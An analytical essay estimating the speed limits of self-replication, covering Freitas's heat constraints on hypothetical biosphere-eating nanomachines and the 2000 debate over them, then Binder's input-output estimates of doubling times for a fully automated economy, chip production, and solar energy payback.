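Machines could turn the rest of the carbon into copies if they also ran on sunlight. This would add little heat, since most sunlight that reaches the ground turns into heat anyway, but the supply of sunlight would limit how fast they could build. Freitas considers machines made of rock minerals that cover all the land and capture visible light with 30% efficiency for eight hours a day. They would collect about 6×10¹⁵ watts, enough to build 6×10⁷ kg per second. At that rate, about a ninth of what the heat limit allows at 300 K, they would take 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

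Airborne machines that built themselves from carbon dioxide would meet a different limit, because they would shade one another. Freitas calculates that such a population could block out the Sun in about two days. After that, the population could grow only at a constant rate and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

### A real atmosphere and ocean

Freitas models the Earth as a bare ball with no greenhouse gases. He notes that these gases would amplify the warming, and suggests that a realistic emissivity of 0.69 would lengthen the last doubling by about 40%. That estimate is roughly right for the hottest cases but fails for the cases he relies on. With an emissivity of 0.69 and the same sunlight, the Earth would settle at 306 K with no machines on it, so a limit of 300 K would leave no room for the machines' waste heat.

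This is because his formula treats all the sunlight reaching the Earth as absorbed, when the planet reflects about 30% of it. That makes the model too warm, but the model also ignores the greenhouse effect, which makes it too cold. With an emissivity of 0.97 the two errors nearly cancel, giving 281 K, seven degrees below the real average, so correcting only one of them would make the model less accurate.

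The greenhouse effect matters more for how strongly the Earth responds to extra heat. Freitas's 4°C case adds 20 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds only about 4, yet climate scientists expect that to warm the Earth by roughly 3°C in the long run, partly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas. At that rate, about 5 watts per square metre would be enough for a lasting 4°C of warming. The spare heat would then be a quarter of Freitas's figure, so ecophagy that stayed within it would take four times as long.

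But this applies to heat that continues for decades. Over a few months, the oceans would absorb much of the heat. By Freitas's figures, warming the oceans by one degree takes 6×10²⁴ joules. Warming just the top 100 metres by one degree would take about 1.6×10²³ joules, which is more than the heat from building all 1.2×10¹⁵ kg of machines at 100 MJ per kilogram.

Freitas considers this but gives it little weight, because the machines would be sitting on leaves and soil, and the heat would have to get from there to the sea. He calculates that if all the heat stayed in the machines and their food, they would warm by about 5,000 degrees. He also calculates that conducting the heat away in 10,000 seconds through a centimetre of still air over the machines would require a temperature difference of 7,000 degrees across that layer. Both calculations use his high figure of 10²³ joules, and neither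 is realistic, because wind and radiation would remove heat much faster.

At the lower estimate of the energy in living things, 1.4×10²² joules, heat storage in the air alone is important. Warming the atmosphere by 1°C takes about 5×10²¹ joules, so that much heat, evenly mixed, would warm it by about 3°C. If ecophagy took only a few days, its pace would depend more on how fast heat can escape from each patch of forest or grassland than on how fast the planet radiates it.

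Heat limits how quickly machines could eat a given piece of land, but only to a matter of days. Freitas puts the energy available in living matter on land at about 10⁸ joules per square metre. Releasing all of it in one day would require shedding nearly 1,200 watts per square metre, about what a perfect radiator gives off at slightly above the boiling point of water. At 300 K, with the spare heat averaged over the globe, it would take 11 days. Dense forest would take longer, and wind would shorten both times.

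### The objections of 2000

Readers began criticizing the argument within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to the Extropians mailing list, where technologists discussed the far future, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) objected that the 20-month case made no sense because it assumed the machines would try to eat the biosphere unnoticed. People would notice the loss of New York well before the planet had warmed by 4°C. Finney considered seven months more plausible, but only for machines that gave off 100 MJ per kilogram. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the time fell to three weeks.

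He also thought 100 MJ was the wrong figure for a hidden attack. Drexler had given it for machines whose designers did not much care about heat, which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to avoid detection. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed and singled out Finney's complaint that Freitas matched extremely advanced defenders against attackers less efficient than green plants. The objection doesn't depend on the plant comparison, which is weak because 38 MJ is probably stored energy.

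Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He agreed that the 20-month case was unrealistic and said it was meant to set limits. On heat, he argued that efficient machines would be slow, because nearly reversible steps take time and it takes energy to move molecules faster than they diffuse. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast, and thought that people should use numbers that looked achievable unless there was a concrete route to Drexler's 0.1 MJ.

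His caution about 0.1 MJ is reasonable, but slower copying would do little to save the biosphere. Suppose the heat per kilogram falls in proportion as copying slows down, as it would if all of it came from drag. A machine that took half an hour to copy itself, instead of 100 seconds, would then give off about 5.5 MJ per kilogram. It would need about a day and a half of exponential growth, and another day and a half to shed the heat of building 1.2×10¹⁵ kg at 300 K. The faster machine would need 27 days for the same job. Real chemistry may not follow this rule, but a designer could slow copying a great deal to reduce the heat.

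Finney (2000) then proposed a harsher scenario, in which an attacker scatters billions or trillions of machines before any start to replicate. The machines tolerate temperatures up to the boiling point. He estimated that their heat output would need six or seven doublings to rise from the level in the 4°C case to the level that would keep the planet at 100°C. (Freitas's formula gives just over five.) At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about ten minutes. Finney thought all life would be dead by then, three weeks before the conversion finished.

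Bradbury (2000) answered that deserts, polar regions and the deep sea hold too little food for uniform growth, so hot spots would reveal the machines. In his rejoinder (2000), Finney said that an attacker could target the forests, and that nobody could deal with billions of hot spots. In another message in the thread (2000), Michael Lorrey raised the problem of crowding, since only the machines at the edge of a colony could reach food. Starting from a very large number of points reduces that problem, because each colony can stay small.

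The machines would not have enough fuel to boil the planet, a point neither side checked. Heating the air alone from 12°C to 100°C would take more than 4×10²³ joules, over 20 times the energy in all living things. The machines might reach the necessary heat output, but at that rate they would run out of food in about 14 hours, long before the air got close to 100°C. Fish in the deep sea would probably survive the heat. On land, the machines would kill whatever they ate without having to boil it.

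Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested three ways for the machines to spread faster than Freitas allowed. One was to begin with chemistry that needs liquid water and switch to other methods as their surroundings heated up. This would raise the temperature ceiling, though McCluskey didn't expect it to change the results much.

The replicators could also move heat from places where they were still feeding to places they had already stripped. McCluskey did not work out the effect, but it could be large, because radiation rises steeply with temperature. By Freitas's formula, a tenth of the Earth's surface at 500 K would shed about three times as much spare heat as the whole surface at 300 K. But pumping heat from a cooler place to a hotter one takes energy, which adds more heat. Moving one joule from 300 K to 500 K takes at least 0.67 joules of work.

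McCluskey's third suggestion was that machines could kill first and digest later. A machine might convert 10% of the living matter around it into copies of itself and hold the remaining 90% in a sort of stomach. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's heat limit suggests. McCluskey concluded that we should calculate the least energy needed to disable living matter, including the energy to build the machines that do it. This is more than a correction to Freitas's numbers, because his heat limit applies to building machines and doesn't determine how many are needed to kill a forest.

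Freitas later suggested that temperature might stop such machines for another reason. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, he reported that diamond-building reactions looked very reliable in his computer simulations at about 80 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, some steps might go wrong and leave errors that the machine could not undo. A factory could refrigerate the site of this chemistry, but Freitas thought a microscopic machine in the open would have no room for the equipment to check each step.

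He asked for $30,000 to study the question, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced a fund to pay for the study. If the suspicion is right, diamond-based machines could not copy themselves outdoors at any speed, and a hotter planet would make their problem worse. This limit would not apply to replicators based on other chemistry, and bacteria already copy themselves at room temperature.

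### The number that decides the result

The heat per kilogram has the widest range of any input. Going from 100 MJ/kg to 0.1 MJ/kg in Freitas's table changes the time by a factor of 1,000. Raising the temperature ceiling from 285 K to the boiling point changes it by a factor of almost 40. Correcting his accounting changes it by a factor of about eight, and replacing his biomass estimate changes it by a factor of two.

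The limited energy in living matter narrows that range somewhat. Machines that waste less heat can turn more of the matter they consume into copies, so cutting the heat per kilogram from 100 MJ to 10 MJ reduces the total heat by only about a factor of three. The time needed to shed the heat at 300 K still ranges from three days at 100 MJ per kilogram to less than 20 minutes at 0.1 MJ. In the last case heat would hardly matter, because copying would take most of the time, about two hours.

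Nobody can measure the heat per kilogram from a machine capable of ecophagy, because none exists. If it matched the 5 MJ per kilogram of a fast-growing bacterium, it would take the Earth about 14 hours at 300 K to shed the heat from consuming the whole biosphere.

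## How fast an automated economy can copy its own capital

Binder estimates that an automated economy could double its output about once a year. The estimate is based on detailed government statistics on what factories use and make, which are available because factories, unlike molecular replicators, already exist. It assumes the US production methods of 2017 and an economy that puts everything it makes into more factories, machines and robots.

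The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

### An economy of steel and machines

Imagine an economy that consists only of steel mills and machine works, all run by robots. A machine in a mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a works makes one new machine a year from 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

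If the economy has 300 machines, it grows fastest with 100 of them in mills and 200 in works. The mills then make 2,000 tonnes of steel, just enough for the works to build 200 machines. Thirty of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 170, a rate of 0.57 a year. At that rate it doubles in 1.2 years. Moving machines from the works to the mills would waste some steel, and moving them the other way would leave some machines idle for lack of steel.

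Adding up machine time gives the same answer. Each new machine takes one machine-year in the works and half a machine-year in the mill, or 1.5 machine-years in total. The stock can therefore produce 1/1.5, or 67%, of its own number each year, while 10% of it wears out. The growth rate depends on how much of existing capital's time is needed to make new capital, counting the whole supply chain.

Input-output tables extend this bookkeeping to a real economy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945, Binder writes, he used them to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and government statisticians turn the answers into a table of what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. In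 an economy that grows at a steady rate g and consumes nothing, output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists each sector's output. Ax is what the sectors use up as they produce, such as the steel that goes into a machine. Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital the sectors need to grow. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g that balances the equation with every sector's output above zero.

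### Binder's result for the United States

In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solved this equation for 398 sectors of the US economy. He assumed that robots and AI could do all the work, that there was no other new technology, and that the economy reinvested everything and had no foreign trade. Data from other rich countries gave similar results.

How fast an automated economy can copy its own capital depends on how many hours a week its equipment runs. If labour cost nothing, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year with equipment running as much as it does now, and at 1.38 a year if every plant ran 168 hours a week. Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants somewhere between that extreme and what he calls emergency use, in which plants operate day and night, as in wartime, but stop for maintenance and cooling.

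The table starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time, so each row includes the costs above it.

| Growth rate per year | Current use | Full use of existing shifts | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With mining and fuel costs doubled | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
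| With construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

Robots are such a small part because each could do so much work. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and can work almost around the clock, doing the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could do the thinking for more than a hundred workers. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at emergency use would drop from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, a doubling time of 18 months.

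The computing figure is the less certain of the two because it depends on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain. His plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, and Binder's tenfold test covers only part of that range.

### Delays and consumption

A half-built factory makes nothing. In the third part of the series, Binder shows the effect of this with a simple model. Suppose capital produces r times its own value each year, but its output takes a time L to become working capital. The growth rate is then the solution of

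g = r e^(−gL).

If r is 1.39, the economy doubles every six months without a delay and once a year with a one-year delay. To double every six months despite the delay, its capital would have to be four times as productive, because the plants opening today would have been started a year ago, when the economy was a quarter of its present size. A delay therefore sets no firm minimum on the doubling time, but the productivity required rises steeply as the doubling time gets shorter. Doubling every week with a one-year delay would require capital 2⁵² times as productive as doubling every week without a delay would.

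When growth is near 0.8 a year, realistic delays slow it moderately. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the average piece of a factory sits idle for only about half the construction time. If this idle time averages six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, growth at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.66 a year. If it averages two years for buildings, growth falls to 0.48, and the economy still doubles in less than 18 months.

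Consumption has a larger effect. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how people trade off present and future consumption. It gives doubling times of 2.2 years at emergency use and 1.2 years at 168 hours a week.

He also argues that competition would push saving up. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. Rivals would therefore have a good reason to save heavily, but we can't infer from this how much saving their citizens would tolerate.

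### The transition from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. With the wrong mix, the first doubling takes longer. Suppose that 280 of the steel economy's 300 machines are in mills, making steel mostly for cars and houses, and only 20 are in machine works. Steel is plentiful, but the works start out making 20 machines a year, fewer than wear out. If every new machine goes to the works and people give up their cars, the stock of machines takes 3.3 years to double. By then the mix is right, and the next doubling takes 1.2 years.

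The United States is in a similar position, because it makes many consumer goods and services but few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for the fastest route from the present economy to the fastest-growing one, without letting consumption fall below today's level. He measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and utilities are the slowest essential sector to expand, while machinery and metals double within months.

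| Assumptions | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Current use of equipment, no delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Emergency use, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Emergency use, half-year delay, 50% of output invested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Emergency use, one-year delay, 30% of output invested | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

Investing more than about 70% of output would not help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts would save only a few months, even under optimistic assumptions about recycling. Much of the country's $50 trillion of fixed assets is housing, shops and hospitals, which people are using and which are of little use to a factory.

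Starting small adds surprisingly little delay. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%.

These times assume a perfect planner who knows from the first day which industries to expand. Binder acknowledges that investors might hesitate and that early projects would probably run slower. He adds that the economy may already have shifted towards automation by the time AI can do everything, which would shorten the transition. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

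### Faster methods, old and new

The production methods used in 2017 suit an economy with expensive labour and slow growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster the economy could grow if engineers chose, from known methods, those suited to free labour and rapid growth.

The safest improvement is to leave out whatever factories have only because people work in them, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year at emergency use, with delays included. Running every plant more like the best ones would help a little.

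Building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would help more. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so durability is worth very little. Using more robot labour and less of other kinds of machinery would help further. All four changes together give about 1.3 a year. Some of the inputs are weak, however, because the upper estimates of how much cheaper each type of capital could be made come from the AI model Claude and not from measurements.

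Binder then found from older US tables that the von Neumann growth rate had more than halved since 1947. Industry became more productive mainly by replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also required more capital for each unit of output. If labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery. For 97 products he could compare across time, Binder let a computer choose among the methods of five different years. He combined this with the improvements above, leaving out the shift to more labour because the older methods already include it. The resulting growth rate was 1.7 to 1.8 a year.

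His central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means capital doubles every four to eight months, before allowing for consumption. He thinks known methods could not go much faster.

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady growth possible with a fixed list of production methods, however the capital is divided among them. Engineers can add methods to the list, which can raise this maximum but can't lower it. So if the tables are right, Binder's figure is a lower bound on the maximum growth rate that physics allows for an automated economy. Binder looks for an upper limit separately, in the fourth part of the series.

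One reader's comment on the third part gives a rough estimate of how much higher the maximum might be. By the reader's calculation, a self-copying machine shop that doubled in about a year would double in about five weeks if it ran nonstop, used shorter-lived equipment and built everything at a fifth of normal size. This uses the same relationship between size and copying time that makes bacteria reproduce faster than elephants, but ovens and electric motors don't speed up when they shrink the way cutting and assembly do.

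### Two quicker estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought essay on the industrial explosion arrives at about one year using two shorter calculations. One compares the value of what factories produce with the value of their capital. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce value equal to that capital. (The essay prints these figures as billions.) Davidson and Hadshar expect that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could cut the time by a further factor of two to four. They estimate a year or less.

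A fixed set of factories would take two years to copy its own capital. If new capital went to work as soon as it was finished, the same figures would give a doubling time of 1.4 years. But both estimates leave out power stations and mines, which would have to grow along with the factories.

The other estimate is based on how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also means building the factories that make them, and building quickly is expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's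 price.

Both estimates are close to a year because both depend on the ratio of capital to yearly output. In modern industry, plant and equipment are worth roughly one or two years of their output. A robot's payback time looks much shorter only because it leaves out most of the other capital the robot needs in order to work. Binder's robots pay for themselves in six weeks, but the economy he describes takes about a year to double.

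The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Binder helped to suggest the first method to Davidson and Hadshar. They put less weight on the second method, and its corrections are partly guesswork. At one point they also describe the likely initial doubling time as "a few years". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

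### Whether growth would speed up

If robots and other capital become half as expensive to make, the same output buys twice as much capital, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would take between one and five doublings of the robot stock. They base this on how many times production had to double before costs halved elsewhere. It took about three doublings for the economy as a whole, between one and two and a half for hardware, and up to ten for some chemicals and energy technologies. Computer chips, a famous exception, needed only a fifth of a doubling.

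If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the capital stock grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years if the doubling time stayed at one year.

Binder's historical figures give a reason to doubt this. US industry gained a great deal of experience between 1947 and 2017, and its costs fell, but its capital became slower to copy itself. Much of the saving was in labour, which would already be cheap in an automated economy. Engineers would presumably focus on saving capital instead, so the trend could reverse, but past cost reductions don't show how quickly.

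Construction delays would also reduce the growth gained from more productive capital. With a one-year delay, doubling capital's productivity can raise growth from 0.57 to 0.85 a year, an increase of about half. The kind of capital that improves most slowly could also hold back the rest, as Davidson and Hadshar themselves note.

### Can chip production keep up?

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, considers AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, along with capable humanoid robots. The engineer estimates that over the next two or three years, these would raise annual growth in chip production only from 7% to about 9%, and in advanced chips from 14% to about 18%. Even at 18%, production would take about four years to double.

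The engineer argues that chip plants are already highly automated and that the slow steps are physical. A leading-edge plant takes two to four years to build. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and each takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. A silicon wafer can spend months passing through thousands of steps, and engineers have to run real wafers repeatedly to find out why chips fail. The engineer calls the growth figures a guess, but other evidence also points to slow expansion. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that East Asian plants have reached volume production in 28 to 32 months. The trade publication Bits&Chips reports that the head of Nvidia has encouraged the chipmaker TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade, or only 7% growth a year.

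In reply to a similar objection, Binder (writing as djbinder) argued that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy can make up for long waits by building more plants. This works if the economy is already growing steadily. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, output grows about fourfold during a 30-month wait, so the economy would have to start each chip plant when output was about a quarter of what it would be once the plant was finished. It could spare the resources for this if data centres take up 0.5% of output.

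It does much less for the first few years, when no new plant could open and ASML's suppliers would still be expanding. Binder said he had not studied chips in detail and that his broad sectors might hide a shortage. Both could be right, because the engineer's forecast covers the next two or three years and Binder's growth rate applies after the transition.

The more computing it takes to do each worker's job, the more a chip shortage would matter. Binder's central estimate is that about 10 million AI chips could do the work of the roughly 160 million people employed in the United States. If that work took 100 times as much computing, which is within Carlsmith's range, it would require a billion chips, and chip production could limit growth for years. Binder agrees that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth substantially, but expects them to fall quickly.

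### Work that machines can't do

Many economists who expect slow growth doubt that machines will soon do everything. Binder cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Jones and Tonetti allow for much more progress. In their model, automating both production and research accelerates growth, but "remarkably" slowly, because the tasks left to people are weak links. If goods need every task, doing most of them faster helps little while the rest stay slow.

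Binder answers that people freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is 4.3 doublings, or about 4.3 years at one doubling a year, and he expects AI to master the last tasks by then. If people still had to do one task in five, workers would run short after a little more than two doublings. Binder also assumes that displaced workers could learn the remaining jobs, which might be the hardest ones.

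Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. Steel and machinery could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly, because abundant goods become cheap and services that only people can provide become a larger share of spending. Those services needn't limit physical output, since an automated mine doesn't depend on childcare. Binder is less convincing when he says that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. Jones and Tonetti find that growth stays slow even after machines have taken over most tasks, so a forecaster can expect slow growth for a long time and still expect full automation eventually.

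### Demand, regulation and likelihood

Growth could also stop because nobody wants more output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is at least three doublings. New products would add to that demand. After that, growth would continue at full speed only if owners wanted factories for some reason other than consumption, such as military strength in an arms race, which is so far only a possibility.

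Governments might forbid automated industry. Binder replies that a country that allowed it would soon be far richer and better armed than one that didn't, so "someone would say yes". Whether he is right depends on politics, which the tables don't measure. By his numbers, slow permits would matter less than a ban, since an economy that reinvested everything could still double in less than 18 months even if buildings took two years on average to come into use. But the faster rates in the third part of the series are based on the assumption that AI eliminates regulatory delay.

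Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because Binder's calculation assumes full automation without estimating how likely it is or when it might happen. In a 2025 interview with Patel, the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected explosive growth, but Erdil did not expect AI to do everything a remote worker can until around 2045, which is compatible with every number in Binder's tables.

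## Energy payback time as a speed limit

An automated economy that doubles every year must also double its energy supply every year, and building solar panels and power stations takes energy. Binder's growth rates for the United States assume that the economy burns fossil fuels as it did in 2017. If it ran on today's solar panels instead, it would grow less than half as fast, because the power supply would take longer to copy itself than any other sector.

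### Why growth cannot exceed 1/T

A system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. Engineers call the energy used to build it, from raw material to finished item, its embodied energy.

Suppose a fleet of solar panels produces power P, and every panel has payback time T. To grow at rate g, the fleet must add capacity of gP each year. Each unit of new capacity costs T years of its own output, so the additions use energy at a rate of gPT. If the panels supply all the energy for building new ones, this can't be more than P, so

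g ≤ 1/T.

The doubling time therefore can't be shorter than 0.693 T. For today's panels, which pay back in about a year, the limit is a little over eight months. For a system that pays back in ten days, it is a week. (The fleet can double in less than its payback time because new panels help to build others long before they have paid for themselves.)

Growth at this limit leaves no energy for anything except building new panels. At a lower rate, the share of energy output that goes into new panels is gT, where g is the continuous growth rate and T is the energy payback time. An economy that doubled every year using panels with a one-year payback time would use 69% of its energy to build more panels.

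Panels also wear out. If each lasts for a time L, the condition becomes gT ≤ 1 − e^(−gL). Wear makes almost no difference if panels last 20 times their payback time, but if they last no longer than their payback time, the fleet can't grow at all. Energy analysts therefore track the energy return, the energy a system produces in its lifetime divided by the energy spent on it. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) builds this ratio into a model of economic growth. In the model, robots make solar panels, and robots and energy make more robots. This can drive growth indefinitely, but only if energy is productive enough at making more energy.

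The energy return shows whether a system can grow, but it's a poor guide to how fast. A panel that takes one year to generate the energy used to make it and lasts 30 years has a return of 30. A plastic film that takes ten days and lasts 300 days has the same return, but a system built from it could grow almost 37 times as fast.

The rule predates the debate about automated economies. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) credits it to a 2009 paper by J. M. Pearce, who asked how fast clean energy could expand and still reduce emissions. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, call the limit the critical growth rate, at which a fleet generates no new energy.

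The solar industry has exceeded this limit. According to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford found that five years earlier the industry had used 75% more energy than its panels produced, and that it probably became a net producer in 2012. A researcher quoted in Carbon Commentary's *Solar panels now pay back the energy used to make them* (2016) explains that solar had grown by 45% a year on average, so it could break even only once the payback time fell below 2.2 years. (With continuous compounding, the threshold is about 2.7 years.) Coal, gas and other power stations supplied the shortfall. A small solar sector can exceed the limit as long as the rest of the economy supplies it with energy, but the rest of the economy can't keep doing so once solar provides most of the supply.

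### Today's solar panels

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives an energy payback time of about one year for solar panels, depending on location, and a market growth rate of about 27% a year. If installed capacity grows at the same rate, building new panels takes energy equivalent to about a quarter of what existing ones produce, so the industry is growing at about a quarter of the limit set by the payback time.

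Energy payback time depends a good deal on location. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for the same system in Canada, so the shortest possible doubling times are under four months in India and almost a year in Canada.

The payback time also depends on the accounting. A common convention credits a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which contains two or three times as much energy. This makes the payback time look too short if the economy has no such power stations and has to use electricity for its furnaces too. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) counts only the electricity. By its figures, each kilowatt of capacity on a Central European rooftop takes 1.7 megawatt-hours to build and produces about 1.1 megawatt-hours a year,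 which gives a payback time of about a year and a half.

Neither figure includes storage. Beck calculates that a mostly wind-powered Central European fleet without storage returns 11 to 16 times the energy put into it. Adding 24 hours of storage in today's batteries cuts this to between 0.7 and 2.3 times, and at the low end the system can't replace itself. A fast-growing economy would do somewhat better, because Beck counts decades of replacement batteries that a young fleet doesn't need yet. It could also run some factories only by day. But today's batteries are still a poor basis for rapid growth.

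In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (June 2026), Binder used the 2017 input-output tables to calculate each sector's payback time, which is how long the sector's capital takes to produce enough of the sector's own output to replace that capital. Steel mills need steel just as power stations need energy, so each sector sets its own growth limit. The table compares the economy as it was with an all-electric one powered by ordinary solar farms.

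| Growth limit per year | 2017 energy supply | All-electric, on solar |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 9.0 | 88.6 |
| Machine tools | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | 1.15 | 0.48 |

Each sector's limit assumes that everything except that sector's own output is available without having to be produced, so the whole economy always grows more slowly than the lowest of these limits. With the 2017 energy supply, the lowest limit is 9.0, nearly eight times the economy's growth rate of 1.15. Making all energy available without having to produce it would raise that rate only to about 1.5.

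Solar power sets a tight limit on growth. Electricity alone would hold it to 0.64 a year, and the solar-powered economy grows at 0.48, doubling every 17 months. In his shorter essay, Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs would double in closer to two years than one.

### The Gibbs floor

A shorter payback time requires either less energy for each kilogram of material or fewer kilograms. Physics leaves little room for the first.

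The Gibbs floor is the least energy that the second law of thermodynamics allows for making a material from its natural feedstock. Aluminium ore, for example, is mostly aluminium bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least 29 MJ per kilogram of metal. Iron binds oxygen less tightly, so its floor is only 6.6 MJ per kilogram. Binder compared the floor with actual embodied energy for 123 materials, and most of the floors were between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram.

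For a few materials, the theoretical minimum energy needed to produce them is below zero. Copper often comes from ores that contain sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. Producing copper still takes 37 MJ per kilogram in practice, partly because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Binder's source gives an embodied energy of 76 MJ per kilogram for aluminium and 13 for steel. The aluminium figure looks worse than it is because it includes the fuel burned to generate the smelter's electricity. The world's most efficient plants use about twice the minimum energy to make iron and aluminium, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Getting closer to the minimum would take extra equipment to recover heat and control the reactions more finely. That equipment also has embodied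 energy, which matters a great deal if the economy is to grow quickly.

The amount of material used is much easier to change than the energy needed to make each kilogram of it. For most common materials, the energy per kilogram differs by no more than a factor of ten, but one layer of a solar panel can be thousands of times thicker than another.

### A solar farm that lasts one year

Most of the mass of today's solar panels helps them survive decades outdoors. Durability matters even less for a fleet that doubles every few weeks than for the factories in the previous section. Binder therefore worked with Claude's help to design a solar power system in which every part lasts one year.

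The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over soil, that a machine unrolls and staples to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. The film has two layers of perovskite between plastic sheets, one to absorb visible light and the other near-infrared. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture.

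A square metre of this film takes 4.1 MJ to make. Beck's figure for ordinary panels works out at about 1,000 MJ, or 250 times as much. At a sunny site, the film would receive an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night and deliver 40, so it would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

Espinosa, Hösel and colleagues (2012), in *Solar cells with one-day energy payback for the factories of the future*, concluded that plastic solar cells could generate as much energy as was used to make them in about a day.

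The rest of the system takes more energy to make than the film. Copper cables collect the current, and converters raise its voltage for transmission. Binder chose silicon switches for the converters because silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly, even though silicon carbide would make the converters lighter. Aluminium lines on steel towers then carry the power to the factories.

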